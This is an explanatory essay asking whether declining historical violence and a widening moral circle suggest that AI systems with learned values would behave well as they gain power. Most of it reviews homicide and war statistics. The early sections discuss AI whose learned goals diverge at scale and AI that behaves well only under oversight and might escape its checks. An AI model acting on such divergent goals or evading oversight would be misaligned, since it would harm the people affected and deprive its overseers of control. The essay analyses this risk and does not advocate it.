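# Declining violence, the widening moral circle, and what they imply about AI values

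## The argument in four steps

Historians and social scientists have long asked whether people have become less violent and more humane over the centuries. The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known modern case that they have, in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), and scholars still dispute his data. More recently, the question has come up in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). People grew enormously richer and more capable over the same centuries, and some writers infer that an AI system that picks up decent values in training may likewise keep or improve them as it gains power. The economist Scott Sumner leans toward this view, and according to *Further thoughts on AI ethics* (2025), he even expects an unaligned AI, one that does not share its makers' values, to have better ethics than an aligned one.

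### The worry about power

Developers train a modern AI system on examples and feedback rather than writing out its values line by line, and the system develops tendencies that nobody specified. Learned values are goals and concerns that an agent acquires through a learning process, without anyone writing them down in advance. People acquire theirs largely through upbringing.

A learned value can match what its teachers intended in every case they have seen and still differ from it in other cases. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early illustration in *Edge instantiation*, a wiki entry last edited in 2016. He took up Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AI systems the goal of making humans smile, which a system could learn from pictures of smiling people. While such a system is weak, it can produce smiles only by making people happy, so its makers conclude that the training worked. Once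 it can rearrange matter on a vast scale, it can get far more smiles by filling space with smiling faces the size of molecules. Yudkowsky argues that this outcome would follow from the goal itself, not from an unlucky misreading, because if only the number of smiles counts, the best-scoring plan makes each face as small as possible. A powerful search will push anything the goal leaves out to an extreme whenever doing so produces more of what the goal includes. By the same logic, a system whose only goal was human safety would eliminate human freedom.

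The philosopher Joe Carlsmith puts the worry more generally in *An even deeper atheism*. Two standards of value can agree about the few options open to a weak agent but disagree about the much larger range open to a strong one. He does not regard this as proven, and thinks it needs a much fuller account of when and why the agreement breaks down. He also quotes a reply from the researcher Katja Grace, who points out that a face without a nose no longer looks like a face, yet image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. AI systems may learn complicated targets better than the smiling-faces story suggests.

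Carlsmith also asks which part of the worry does not apply to humans. Their values are also learned, differ from person to person, and took shape in societies with very little power. The argument from history starts from this similarity, because people have since acquired science, industry and nuclear weapons, and on the optimistic reading their conduct has improved.

### The four claims

Set out in full, the argument makes four claims.

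1. Violence fell.
2. The moral circle widened. (The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or a society counts for their own sake.)
3. Growing wealth and capability caused both changes, and did so by improving what people value.
4. The same cause would act on AI systems with learned values.

The claim that violence has declined depends on records that are comparable between 1400 and 1950, and on a decline too large to be due to chance. It could also hold for one kind of violence and fail for another. A murderer lives under a state that can catch him, but a state that goes to war usually has no higher authority over it. If homicide fell and war did not, the record would mostly be evidence of how people behave under supervision, while the worry about AI concerns a system that nobody can supervise.

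The widening of the moral circle is hard to evaluate because people judge past changes by today's standards. *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (2025), a reply to Sumner, points out that by those standards a trend looks about equally good whether it tracks something lasting or a fad. The claim therefore needs some reason to trust the direction of the change, besides the fact that it produced us. Being inside the circle also doesn't guarantee good treatment. The same reply gives the example of children, whom adults have increasingly kept from wandering about on their own, making them somewhat less happy, and says it is not hard to imagine an AI treating adults the same way.

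The claim about causes has two parts. Wealth and capability must have produced the improvement, not just accompanied it, and they must have done so by changing what people care about. Both parts are hard to establish. On one popular account, large numbers of people reasoned their way to better moral beliefs. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden, 2024) examined the empirical assumptions behind that account and concluded that the available evidence supports none of them. The reply to Sumner suggests that cost explains much of the improvement. It notes that most people know the ethical case against factory-farmed chicken but respond mainly to the price. On this view, getting richer makes people somewhat kinder to animals because they can afford to be, but getting cleverer does not. That would be a bad sign if looking after humans took a lot of an AI's resources.

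Even a true account of the human past might not apply to machines. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) treats past moral progress as weak evidence about a world with advanced AI, partly because liberal values may have spread by helping economies to grow when human labour was still worth paying for. The reply to Sumner gives a different reason for doubt. It puts the probability above 90% that the dominant agents of the future will cooperate with one another under an ethical system at least as advanced as ours, but expresses much less confidence that they will also cooperate with humans.

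The claims about violence and the moral circle provide separate evidence, so if one is false, the argument is weaker but can still rest on the other. The claims about causes and about AI turn that evidence into a forecast, so if either is false, even an accurate history may not support any conclusion about AI. A reader who gives each of the four claims an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument only about a 40% chance.

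None of this would show that AI systems will behave badly, because there are grounds for optimism that don't depend on the history of violence. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) expects AI systems to be more virtuous than people because developers build them with moral aims in mind, whereas no such aims guided human evolution. But Bentham's Bulldog still wants strong evidence against hidden motives, and a record of good low-stakes decisions, before anyone hands high-stakes decisions to AI systems.

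### Values, incentives and constraints

Behaviour can improve because people's values improve, because incentives reward good conduct more, or because constraints make bad conduct harder. We can't tell from death counts which of these changes occurred.

Suppose the herders in a valley kill ten of their own a year in quarrels over grazing and insults, and a generation later they kill two a year. This fall could have at least three explanations. Parents may have raised their children to value their neighbours' lives, so that most of them no longer want to kill anyone. Or the herders may hate one another as much as ever but have concluded that killing would leave them worse off, because a magistrate now hangs killers and a wool merchant won't trade with feuding families. Or the local lord's men may have confiscated every blade in the valley, so that herders who would still gladly kill, and would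 still gain by it, mostly can't.

The difference between the valleys shows when circumstances change. If the magistrate dies and the merchant goes elsewhere, the killing resumes in the valley that had only incentives. In the disarmed valley, it resumes as soon as somebody smuggles in knives. In the valley where the herders' values changed, the number of killings may stay at two. If one herder in each valley acquired a private army, his neighbours would have reason to hope for restraint only where he had come to care about them.

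Real cases are more mixed than this. A prison constrains the person inside it and gives everybody outside an incentive. Values can also change after incentives are introduced, and the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell think this may have happened with murder in Europe. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), they start from a roughly fiftyfold fall in European homicide rates over five and a half centuries. If the main causes were states that punished private violence and markets that rewarded people for getting along with strangers, they argue, then the early part of the fall was a moral improvement that did not come from better moral motives or reasoning. A king who imposed peace may have done so purely for his own advantage. But they add that many people today seem to have absorbed a norm against killing, one that covers strangers as well as kin, and do not refrain merely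 out of fear.

*Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the philosophical literature, likewise reports that changes in moral belief or motivation do not seem to have caused the fall in murder. It distinguishes a broad sense of moral progress, which includes any morally desirable change, from narrower senses. In one narrower sense, a change counts only if people brought it about by using or improving their moral capacities. The broad sense is too weak for the argument about AI. An AI system that behaves well while its developers can retrain it or switch it off is in the position of a herder under the magistrate, and its good conduct is compatible with almost any values.

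The same ambiguity affects the moral circle. In 212 the Roman emperor Caracalla extended citizenship to all free adult men in the territories Rome controlled. This looks like a striking case of inclusion, but Buchanan and Powell note that some historians suspect he wanted more taxpayers, more recruits or less unrest. He may well have extended citizenship without caring about any of the people who gained it.

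### A capable society and a powerful agent

The word "power" is ambiguous in another way, since it can mean capability or control over other people. A whole society can grow more capable without any member gaining much control over the others. Almost everyone has become more capable, and the checks on each person have grown too. A Dutch shopkeeper today can cross a continent in an afternoon and cure infections that killed medieval kings. But she is no more able to get away with robbing her neighbours than her ancestors were, and very likely less able, because the neighbours have telephones and the town has a police force.

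One agent's power over others is different. At its limit it becomes unchecked power, which means the others cannot resist the agent, remove it or withhold anything it needs. Yudkowsky's smile-maximising system has unchecked power. Most of the long-run statistics on violence describe societies that became more capable, so they are only indirect evidence of what a single agent would do once nobody could stop it.

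Carlsmith argues that human coexistence depends partly on shared norms, but also on checks and balances, incentives and hard power. As a result, people seldom have to find out what their neighbours would do with absolute power. He still thinks values matter, because an AI might upset the existing balance of power, and a world divided among several AI systems indifferent to humans would still be bad for humans. His point also limits what the historical record can show. If people grew gentler under checks that tightened as they grew richer, their record is weak evidence of how an agent would behave once it had escaped its checks.

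### Rates, fat tails and chance

Before explaining a fall in violence, we have to show that there was one, and the result can depend on whether we use the number of people killed or the rate per head, which divides that number by the population. *Vindicating Moral Progress?* (Blog of the APA, 2021) repeats estimates that the Thirty Years War of 1618 to 1648 killed about 20% of Europe's people through violence, famine and disease, while the First World War killed about 5%. By rate, the earlier war was four times as deadly. But Europe had several times as many people in 1914 as in 1618, so the First World War could have killed as many people or more.

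Both measures are legitimate. The rate gives a person's risk of being killed by violence, while the count gives the scale of the destruction and is arguably the safer guide to whether the causes of war have changed. One reason, which the computer scientist Aaron Clauset gives in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), is that world population has risen so steeply over the past 200 years that dividing by it nearly always produces an apparent decline, even if wars have stayed as large and as frequent as before. Dividing by population also assumes that each extra person anywhere adds equally to the violence, which would mean that doubling the number of Canadians makes a war in Yemen bloodier. Clauset grants that population must play some part in the size of wars, though probably not a simple one.

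Wars also vary in size more than most people would expect. The smallest in the data Clauset uses have 1,000 battle deaths (deaths directly from fighting), which is the data set's cutoff, and the largest, the Second World War, has more than 16.6 million. A distribution like this has a fat tail, meaning that rare, enormous events make up much of the total, so an average taken from a sample is unreliable. A power law is one kind of fat-tailed distribution. Under a power law, each doubling in size cuts the chance of an event by the same factor, so the chance of a very large event shrinks slowly and never reaches zero.

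To show how strange this is, Clauset imagines an America in which heights follow a power law but the average stays at its real value of about 1.7 metres. Some 180 million people would be only 17 centimetres tall. Nearly 60,000 would be as tall as the tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, 10,000 would be as tall as an adult male giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, at 381 metres. If you walked past everyone in random order, keeping a running average, you would pass tiny people for a very long time, and the average would look settled until you met a giant. Adding the 381-metre person to a sample of a thousand people would raise the average by nearly 38 centimetres, whereas adding the tallest man on record to a sample of the same size in the real America raises it by about a millimetre.

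The line of people also illustrates a stationary process, meaning one whose rules do not change over time. A fair die is stationary, yet it sometimes goes many throws without a six, and the line can likewise go a long time without a giant. If the process that generates wars is stationary, any apparent trend in its output is chance, and with a fat tail these misleading stretches can last for decades. The long peace is the period since 1945 with no direct war between the leading powers and few very large wars between states. It may reflect a real change in how states behave, or it may be a chance stretch during which the risk of a very large war has stayed the same.

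## Homicide and war deaths before and after states

Homicide has a longer record than any other kind of violence, and chance distorts it less than it distorts the record of war. A murderer seldom kills more than a few people, so no single event can swing the average for a century. Doubts about the homicide record mostly concern the documents. Societies without states kept none, so scholars rely on skeletons and on what anthropologists saw or heard.

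### Killings in Europe since the Middle Ages

Between 1253 and 1278, London had about 15 homicides per 100,000 people a year, if its population was around 40,000. The estimate comes from the records of a panel of royal judges who sat in 1278 to hear every felony since the panel's last visit, twenty-five years earlier. The clerks recorded 145 homicides, or about six a year. A typical case was a quarrel that turned into a fight, often after drinking, and two of the quarrels followed a game of chess.

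Historians estimate most medieval homicide rates by counting the killings in a surviving record, then dividing by the number of years it covers and by a rough population estimate. In *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, the criminologist Manuel Eisner (2003) collected about 390 such estimates from more than ninety publications and joined them to national statistics for ten countries. Most of the older estimates come from court records, which include only killings for which someone was accused. Some come from coroners' inspections of bodies, which also include killings by unknown people, and a few come from registers of people whom a town had banished for homicide.

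Eisner's average homicide rates for Europe, per 100,000 people a year, are 32 for the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, 41 for the fifteenth, 19 for the sixteenth, 11 for the seventeenth, 3.2 for the eighteenth, 2.6 for the nineteenth and 1.4 for the twentieth. The rate fell 29-fold from the fifteenth century to the twentieth. The political scientist Ted Robert Gurr had drawn much the same curve in 1981 from about thirty English estimates, far fewer than Eisner collected.

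The regions followed different paths, as a selection of Eisner's regional averages shows. An asterisk marks an average of fewer than five estimates.

| Period | England | Netherlands and Belgium | Scandinavia | Germany and Switzerland | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 23 | 47 | – | 37 | 56* |
| 15th century | – | 45 | 46 | 16 | 73* |
| 16th century | 7 | 25 | 21 | 11 | 47 |
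| 1600–1649 | 6 | 6* | 24 | 11 | 32* |
| 1750–1799 | 1 | 4 | 0.7 | 8* | 9 |
| 1850–1874 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2 | 12 |
| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 1975–1994 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

Homicide rates fell first in England and the Low Countries. Nobody can date the start of the English decline, because few usable records survive between the late fourteenth century and the middle of the sixteenth. Scandinavia stayed very violent until about 1620, but its rates then fell fast. By 1754, when Sweden began national death statistics, Sweden's rate was 1.3 per 100,000 people a year. Italy's decline came centuries later. In the early 1880s the district of Palermo still had a rate of 45.1, while the district of Milan had 3.6.

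Modern wealth came too late to explain most of the fall in European homicide. By the eighteenth century the average homicide rate was about a thirteenth of its fifteenth-century level, but industry had not yet made most Europeans much richer.

### Missing records, better medicine and the rise after 1960

Medieval homicide records are incomplete. The historian Pieter Spierenburg compared coroners' inspections with court files from late medieval and early modern Amsterdam and concluded that perhaps only one homicide in ten brought a suspect to court. Courts became better at catching killers over time. If early records missed more killings than later ones did, both medieval homicide rates and the decline since then were larger than estimated.

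A change of source can also make the homicide rate appear to fall when it didn't. The German and Swiss average drops from 37 to 16 around the start of the fifteenth century, and Eisner thinks this probably reflects a switch in documents. Most of the fourteenth-century estimates come from banishment lists, which named many suspects who had fled without a trial. Towns then stopped banishing people without trial, so for the fifteenth century historians had to use court proceedings, which covered fewer of the killings. Any single step in the series is therefore unreliable, particularly in regions with few estimates. Charts can also make the estimates look more exact than they are. Our World in Data's *Homicide rates across Western Europe* (2026), which uses a later series of Eisner's, plots an estimate covering several years as a single point in the middle of that period.

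Uncertainty about population figures is a weaker objection. Historians' estimates of a medieval town's population could easily be wrong by half, but errors of that size can't produce a tenfold fall in the homicide rate, let alone a fiftyfold one, unless they all run in the same direction. Within any one century, the highest group of homicide estimates is typically about ten times the lowest. Some of that variation is error, and some is probably real, since homicide rates vary a great deal from place to place today.

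Some historians reject these long-term comparisons entirely. *Hard numbers*, a critical reassessment of the long-term decline, points out that the method assumes authorities punished and documented killings fairly consistently, even before official statistics existed. Others object that comparing the counts is misleading because violence meant different things in different centuries. That difference hardly matters to the victim, but it matters more to anyone trying to infer values from the counts, because a man who killed over an insult when his neighbours expected him to may have been less unusual, and perhaps less callous, than a man who does so now.

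The objection Eisner takes most seriously is that some of the fall in homicide could reflect better surgery rather than fewer attacks. Many people who died of a stab wound in 1450 would survive it today. The historian Eric Monkkonen suggested estimating this effect from the time between injury and death. Most victims who died within an hour or two would probably die today as well, whereas modern treatment could save most of those who lived longer than a day. In mid-nineteenth-century New York, about a quarter of victims died at once and another quarter within a day. In seventeenth-century Castile, 37% died at once and about a third more within a day.

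Even if we generously assume that modern doctors could have saved everyone who did not die at once, and that New York's figures held for the fifteenth century, that century's rate of 41 would drop only to about 10, still seven times the twentieth-century average. Most scholars also agree that medicine did little for the wounded before the late nineteenth century, when most of the decline had already happened. Better medicine therefore can't explain the decline before 1800, though it may explain some of the decline after 1900.

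Better medicine also makes the later rise look smaller than it was. Most European countries had their lowest recorded homicide rates around 1950. In *Modernity Strikes Back?*, Eisner reports that robbery, assault and homicide began to rise across the Western world in the late 1950s or early 1960s. England's average homicide rate rose from 0.7 in 1950–1974 to 1.2 in 1975–1994, and Scandinavia's doubled. The rise was small compared with the long fall before it, and it returned England to roughly its level of a century earlier. But it happened in some of the richest and best-educated societies that had ever existed, while they were still getting richer. Eisner attributes both the long fall and the later rise mainly to changes in how often men attacked other men in public places.

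### The latest homicide figures

The global homicide rate fell from 5.9 per 100,000 in 2015 to 5.1 in 2024, after a decade at around 6, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). Rates differ as much between regions today as they have between centuries in Europe. In 2024, the rate was 0.9 in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, about 11.7 in sub-Saharan Africa, and 19.3 in Latin America and the Caribbean. The Latin American and Caribbean rate equals Eisner's average for sixteenth-century Europe. The sub-Saharan figure is uncertain because several countries in the region have little data.

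The US murder rate fell to 4.1 per 100,000 people in 2025, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). That ties with 1955 and 1956 as the lowest rate since the bureau's estimates began in 1936. Preliminary counts for the first half of 2026 show 23% fewer murders than in the same months of 2025. The record is somewhat uncertain because the FBI has used its present method only since 1960 (Poynter, 2026), and health statistics show slightly lower homicide rates in a few years of the 1950s, according to crime analyst Jeff Asher in Michigan Public's *U.S. murder rate approaches a record low* (2026).

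Even this record low is about the level Eisner gives for England in the second half of the seventeenth century. Americans today are vastly richer than the English were then, so wealth alone does not determine how often people kill one another. The rate was 6.6 in 2022, so it fell by more than a third in three years. A country of 340 million people is unlikely to have changed its values that quickly, but incentives, opportunities and policing can change much faster. A homicide rate can therefore move this much without any deep change in what people care about.

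### Societies without states

Pinker argued that people in societies without states were far more likely to die violently than people in states, even in the twentieth century with its world wars and genocides. Some of his evidence came from archaeology. At various ancient sites, researchers had worked out what share of the dead showed signs of a violent death. The shares ranged from 0 to 60%, with an average of 15%, according to passages of his book quoted in Mr. Gadfly's *Changing Minds*. The rest of his evidence came mostly from anthropologists and historians, who had estimated yearly death rates in existing or recent societies.

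Pinker published these numbers as bar charts, and Our World in Data's *Data review* (2013) used his sources to recover and check them. The review lists rates for 28 non-state societies, which average about 490 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year. The rates vary widely, with 20 for the Andaman Islanders and 1,450 for the Kato of California in the 1840s. Among states, Germany had a rate of 160 for 1900 to 1990, Russia 150 and Japan 30. For the whole world in the twentieth century, the review repeats Pinker's figure of 60 per 100,000 a year, which he calculated by dividing 180 million deaths from war and genocide by 100 years and by an average population of 3 billion.

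Some of the non-state rates rest on very few deaths. Among the Goilala of New Guinea, a population of just over 150 lost 29 people to killings in 35 years, a rate of about 550 per 100,000 a year. Ten more deaths in a single raid would have raised the rate by a third. The periods also differ in length. The figure for the Mtetwa of southern Africa covers 1806 to 1814 and that for the Chippewa of Minnesota covers 1825 to 1832, whereas Germany's covers ninety years with long stretches of peace. If someone recorded those few years because there was a war, the comparison is unfair to the smaller societies. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, a cross-cultural study, mentions several scholars who criticise Pinker for grouping deaths from such different spans of time and space.

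The archaeological sample has a similar problem. Its highest figure comes from Crow Creek in South Dakota, where attackers killed more than 500 of about 800 villagers around 1325. This single massacre shows that people without states could kill most of a village, but we can't infer from it what share of people in that region usually died by violence.

The anthropologist R. Brian Ferguson made the best-known criticism of this sample in *Pinker's List* (2013). He argued that it exaggerates how many people died in prehistoric wars because it consists of unusually violent cases and counts some of them twice. The review does list one burial ground in Nubia twice, under different names, once with 46% violent deaths and once with 21.4%. Both figures trace back to the same 1968 publication.

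Our World in Data found no sign that Pinker had cherry-picked cases, since he used every one that his sources gave. But the same question applies to how the cases in those sources were chosen. Ferguson traces much of the modern belief in constant prehistoric war to a 1996 book by the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley, who graphed nine archaeological cases and concluded that war probably caused between 7% and 40% of all deaths in prehistory. Someone writing about ancient war will naturally collect sites with signs of war, so a sample can include every case in its sources and still be badly unrepresentative.

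Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg tried to avoid this bias in 2013 by drawing 21 societies of mobile foragers from a standard anthropological sample, without regard to how warlike they were. They examined 148 killings. Lone individuals committed more than half of them, and almost two-thirds came from accidents, family disputes, executions within the group or personal motives such as rivalry over a woman. Fry and Söderberg concluded that most were homicides and only a minority were acts of war. This is good evidence that foragers did not live in constant war, but it doesn't show that they lived safely. In a band of fifty people, one murder every twenty years makes a rate of 100 per 100,000 a year, about 24 times the American murder rate of 2025. The !Kung of the Kalahari, whom outsiders called "the harmless people", had a rate of 42 before a state established firm authority over them and 29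 afterwards.

In 2016, José María Gómez and colleagues gathered causes of death for about a thousand mammal species and some 600 human populations. Based on our place on the mammal family tree, they predicted that killings by other humans would cause about 2% of human deaths, much as in other primates. Ferguson, in Scientific American's *War Scholar Critiques New Study of Roots of Violence*, notes that actual remains also gave a figure of about 2% for the Old Stone Age samples from Europe, Asia and Africa and for early populations in the Americas. The commonly cited figure is 15 to 25%.

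Pinker (2022), in *A 2022 Update on Rates of Prestate Violence*, cites the same study as support because it also found more violence in societies without states than in modern ones. The two readings are compatible because Pinker's category includes stateless farmers and herders as well as foragers. He complains that critics confuse a claim about governments with a claim about hunter-gatherers.

He regards John Halstead and Phil Thomson's *Violence Before Agriculture* as the most sophisticated analysis so far, although it revises his own estimates downward. He reports its results as about 124 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year among hunter-gatherers, 277 among early agriculturalists and 595 among subsistence farmers, compared with 75 for the world in the twentieth century and 8 in the twenty-first.

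These figures support Pinker's claim that modern people are safer, but they weaken the case for a simple link between capability and peace. All humans were hunter-gatherers for about 96% of our species' existence. Farming then let people feed far larger populations and build permanent villages, but in Halstead and Thomson's figures it is associated with more killing. Violence seems to have risen as people gained this power over nature and fallen only later, under governments. The gap between foragers and the twentieth century is also modest. At 124, the average forager was safer than the average German between 1900 and 1990.

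The much lower figure of 8 for this century covers only a couple of decades, and most of it must be homicide, since the world's homicide rate alone has been between 5 and 6. Because war deaths are so fat-tailed, we can infer little about the long-run average from a short period without a world war. One war that killed 1% of the world's people would add 10 deaths per 100,000 a year to the average for an entire century, more than doubling a rate of 8.

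### What happens to the rate as populations grow

All of these comparisons divide deaths by population, and some anthropologists think this makes small societies look violent merely because they are small. If raiders enter a village at night and kill five people before the rest wake up, a village of 100 loses 5% of its people and a village of 1,000 loses 0.5%, even though the raiders are equally murderous in both cases.

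Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt tested this idea in 2017 with yearly war deaths from 11 chimpanzee communities, 24 human groups without states, and the countries that fought in the two world wars. A Scientific American article about the study, *Steven Pinker*, reports that larger human societies lost a smaller share of their people but more people in total. Among the chimpanzees, the number of deaths had no relation to the size of the community, according to a passage from the study quoted in Vridar's *Challenging Steven Pinker's Better Angels View of Human Nature* (2019). Falk compares small societies to a person alone in a dark alley, who is more vulnerable than a person in a football crowd but no more violent.

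Pinker dismissed this as "mindless curve-fitting". He pointed out that the Soviet Union lost far more people than India in the Second World War because Hitler invaded it and was thousands of miles from India, and that population size had little to do with the difference. He also thought the deaths in Falk and Hildebolt's data varied too wildly to support any firm rule about population size.

Oka, Kissel and colleagues (2017), in *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties*, put the idea in mathematical form. Suppose that the number of deaths D grows as a power of the population P:

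D = c × P^b

Here c is a constant and b is the exponent that sets how fast deaths grow. Dividing both sides by P gives the rate per head:

D / P = c × P^(b − 1)

If b is 1, deaths grow in proportion to the population, so the death rate stays the same. If b is below 1, the rate falls as the population grows, even though c and b, the only terms in the formula that could represent how warlike people are, haven't changed. Oka and colleagues estimated b at 0.82 for countries in the two world wars. Applying that exponent to an imaginary society of 1,000 people that loses ten in a war gives the following results.

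| Population | Deaths | Deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 437 | 437 |
| 10 million | about 19,000 | 191 |
| 1 billion | about 832,000 | 83 |

The death rate falls to a twelfth of its starting value while the number of deaths grows more than 80,000-fold. Going from 1,000 people to 10 million is enough to cut the rate by a factor of five. That is larger than the gap between Halstead and Thomson's hunter-gatherers and the twentieth-century world, so an effect of this size could explain the gap even if nobody had become more peaceful.

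It is less certain that population has this effect. Oka and colleagues measured the size of fighting forces in 295 societies and found that it grew as population to the power 0.86, so larger societies sent a smaller share of their people to fight. They suggest this is because a small society can call up nearly every trained man for a raid and send him back to his fields afterwards, whereas a state has to feed, arm and house a standing army. But when they analyzed small societies and states separately, the exponent was 0.96 in each group, close enough to 1 that the share of fighters hardly changed with size. Most of the difference between the groups came from the constant multiplier, which was 0.08 for small societies and 0.02 for states. The fall may therefore have more to do with becoming a state than with having more people, which is closer to Pinker's view than to theirs, but the sample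 included only 18 small societies, too few to be sure.

The comparison also uses anthropologists' counts of fighters in small societies during conflicts, while 95 of the states were neither at war nor conscripting soldiers. When Oka and colleagues adjusted for population and looked only at states with conscription or a war, they found no significant difference between small societies and states in how heavily they committed people to fighting. Much of this result comes from the population adjustment, which treats a lower share of fighters as normal for a larger society.

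In their results, though, deaths grew faster than the size of the force. They grew as its size to the power 1.18, so doubling the number of fighters multiplied the deaths by about 2.3. Oka and colleagues suspect that the extra deaths are largely civilian, since a large war can wreck the food supply and public health of a whole country. They cite the Biafran war, which had about 150,000 fighters and around a million dead, at most 75,000 of them combatants. Multiplying the two exponents, 0.86 and 1.18, gives about 1.01, which would mean that deaths rise almost exactly in proportion to population and the rate per head does not fall. This is only a rough check, because the two exponents come from different sets of data, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the 0.82 from the world wars. In a set of smaller wars fought by the United States and Britain, population had no significant relation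 to deaths.

Population growth does not explain the fall in European homicide. With an exponent of 0.82, a 29-fold fall in the rate would require the population to grow more than a hundred-million-fold. Some kinds of violence have much lower exponents. *Violence, city size and geographical isolation in African cities* finds that casualties from violent events grow as city population to the power of about 0.49. Even with that exponent, Europe would have needed about 700 times as many people, but its population has grown roughly tenfold since the fifteenth century. Medieval England also shows the opposite pattern, with higher homicide rates in towns than in villages. Estimates for fourteenth-century London and Oxford run from 25 to 110, while those for other parts of England are typically between 8 and 25.

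Dividing war deaths by population may be too crude. Clauset objects to using the world's population and thinks a realistic adjustment would also have to include alliances, distance, trade and forms of government, which would mean modelling the causes of war rather than just rescaling the deaths.

The usual reply is that a person's risk of dying in a conflict is worth knowing whatever produced it. Someone choosing which century to be born in should look at the rate of conflict deaths and needn't care whether it is low because people are kinder or because there are more of them. Oka and colleagues accept that the risk to a randomly chosen person falls as societies grow.

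Inferring values from death rates is harder, especially for war. Most homicides have one killer or a few, so the homicide rate roughly tracks how common killers are in a population. In a war between states, a handful of rulers can send millions of people to fight. The war death rate measures how dangerous those rulers were to an average person, but it is very weak evidence of how restrained they were. How often states go to war and how large they let the wars become are better evidence of their rulers' restraint.

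## Cirillo and Taleb's case that the data show no decline in war

If rulers have become more restrained, a long enough record of wars should show them starting fewer wars or keeping them smaller. Cirillo and Taleb (2015) compiled such a record for the past two thousand years in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, and concluded that it does not support the idea that war has declined. They argue mainly against Pinker. Pasquale Cirillo is a statistician, and Nassim Nicholas Taleb is a former trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, a popular book about rare events with enormous consequences. A physics journal published their paper in 2016.

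### Two thousand years of wars

The data set contains 565 conflicts, from Boudicca's revolt against the Romans in AD 60 to the war against Islamic State in 2015. Each killed more than 3,000 people, counting both soldiers and civilians. The data set excludes smaller conflicts because historians are much more likely to have missed them. Most of the conflicts are wars between states or civil wars, but the set also includes killings by some dictatorships, such as Stalin's and Mao's, because earlier studies had included them.

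A few of these conflicts account for most of the deaths. *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, a plainer account that Cirillo and Taleb wrote for a Nobel symposium, reports that the median conflict killed 40,000 people and three-quarters killed fewer than 182,000, but the average death toll was about 1.07 million.

Many of the death tolls are little better than guesses. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 million to 36 million deaths. The high figure comes from a drop in the population recorded by the census, which may be partly because the rebellion scattered the officials who took it. Where sources disagree, the data set records a low, a middle and a high estimate.

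It is also unclear what counts as one war. Pinker treated the Mongol invasions as a single event, although they lasted more than a century and historians divide them into anywhere from 12 to 55 conflicts. Lumping old wars together makes the past seem to have had fewer but far bigger wars, so in the symposium paper Cirillo and Taleb split any conflict longer than 25 years into shorter ones.

They analyzed the raw death tolls and also a rescaled version, which shows how many people each war would have killed if it had taken the same share of the 7.2 billion people alive in 2015:

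rescaled deaths = deaths × (7.2 billion / world population at the time)

This is the rate per head in another form, and it greatly changes the ranking of wars. The figures below come from applying the formula to the paper's middle estimates.

| Conflict | Deaths | World population at the time | Rescaled deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Kingdoms, China, 220–280 | 38 million | 202 million | 1,352 million |
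| An Lushan rebellion, 755–763 | 13 million | 240 million | 389 million |
| First World War | 15 million | 1,777 million | 63 million |
| Second World War | 73 million | 2,307 million | 228 million |

In raw numbers the Second World War is the largest conflict on record, but in rescaled numbers it is about a sixth the size of the Three Kingdoms wars. Wars therefore appear to shrink over time in the rescaled numbers. Cirillo and Taleb think this is misleading, but they used the rescaled numbers for their main results, partly to answer Pinker with the kind of numbers he uses.

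### Why the fitted average is infinite

An ordinary average of past wars is a poor guide when one war can outweigh hundreds of others. The paper instead uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare, very large events. One of its central results is that, for a wide range of distributions, the values above a high enough threshold follow roughly the same curve, called the generalized Pareto distribution. If W is the number of deaths above the threshold, the chance that W exceeds some size w is

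P(W > w) = (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets how fat the tail is. For large w the curve is a power law, and the higher ξ is, the more slowly the chance of a war shrinks as its size increases.

For the raw data, the curve fits above a threshold of 25,000 deaths, which 331 of the conflicts exceed, and the best estimate of ξ is 1.50. For the rescaled data, the threshold is 145,000 deaths and the estimate is 1.59. With standard errors of about 0.12 or 0.13, both estimates are well above 1.

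When ξ is above 1, the average is infinite. Suppose ξ is 1.5. Each time we double the size of war, the chance of a war at least that large falls to about 63% of what it was. But such a war kills twice as many people, so each doubling adds about 1.26 times as much to the average as the one before, and the sum grows without limit. In practice, the average death toll of the wars seen so far would tend to keep rising as we collected more data.

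War deaths can't have an infinite average, because no war can kill more people than are alive. The fitted curve has no such limit, so it gives some probability to wars that kill 50 billion people.

### The shadow mean

To build in the limit, Cirillo and Taleb converted each rescaled death toll Y into a new number Z that has no upper limit:

Z = L − H × log((H − Y) / (H − L))

L is the threshold of 145,000, H is the world population of 7.2 billion, and the logarithm is natural. Cirillo and Taleb call Z the "dual" of Y. The conversion changes little for any recorded war, but Z grows without limit as deaths approach the world population.

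| Deaths, Y | Dual value, Z |
|---|---|
| 228 million (Second World War, rescaled) | 232 million |
| 1,352 million (Three Kingdoms, rescaled) | about 1.5 billion |
| 3.6 billion (half of humanity) | about 5 billion |
| 7.1 billion | about 31 billion |
| 7.2 billion (everyone) | infinite |

They could then fit the generalized Pareto curve to Z, where an unlimited tail makes sense, and convert the result back into deaths. The average they obtained is the shadow mean, their estimate of the true average size of a war above the threshold. Its formula is

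E[Y] = L + (H − L) × e^(αk) × (αk)^α × Γ(1 − α, αk)

where α is 1/ξ, k is σ/H, and Γ(·,·) is the upper incomplete gamma function, a standard function that software can calculate.

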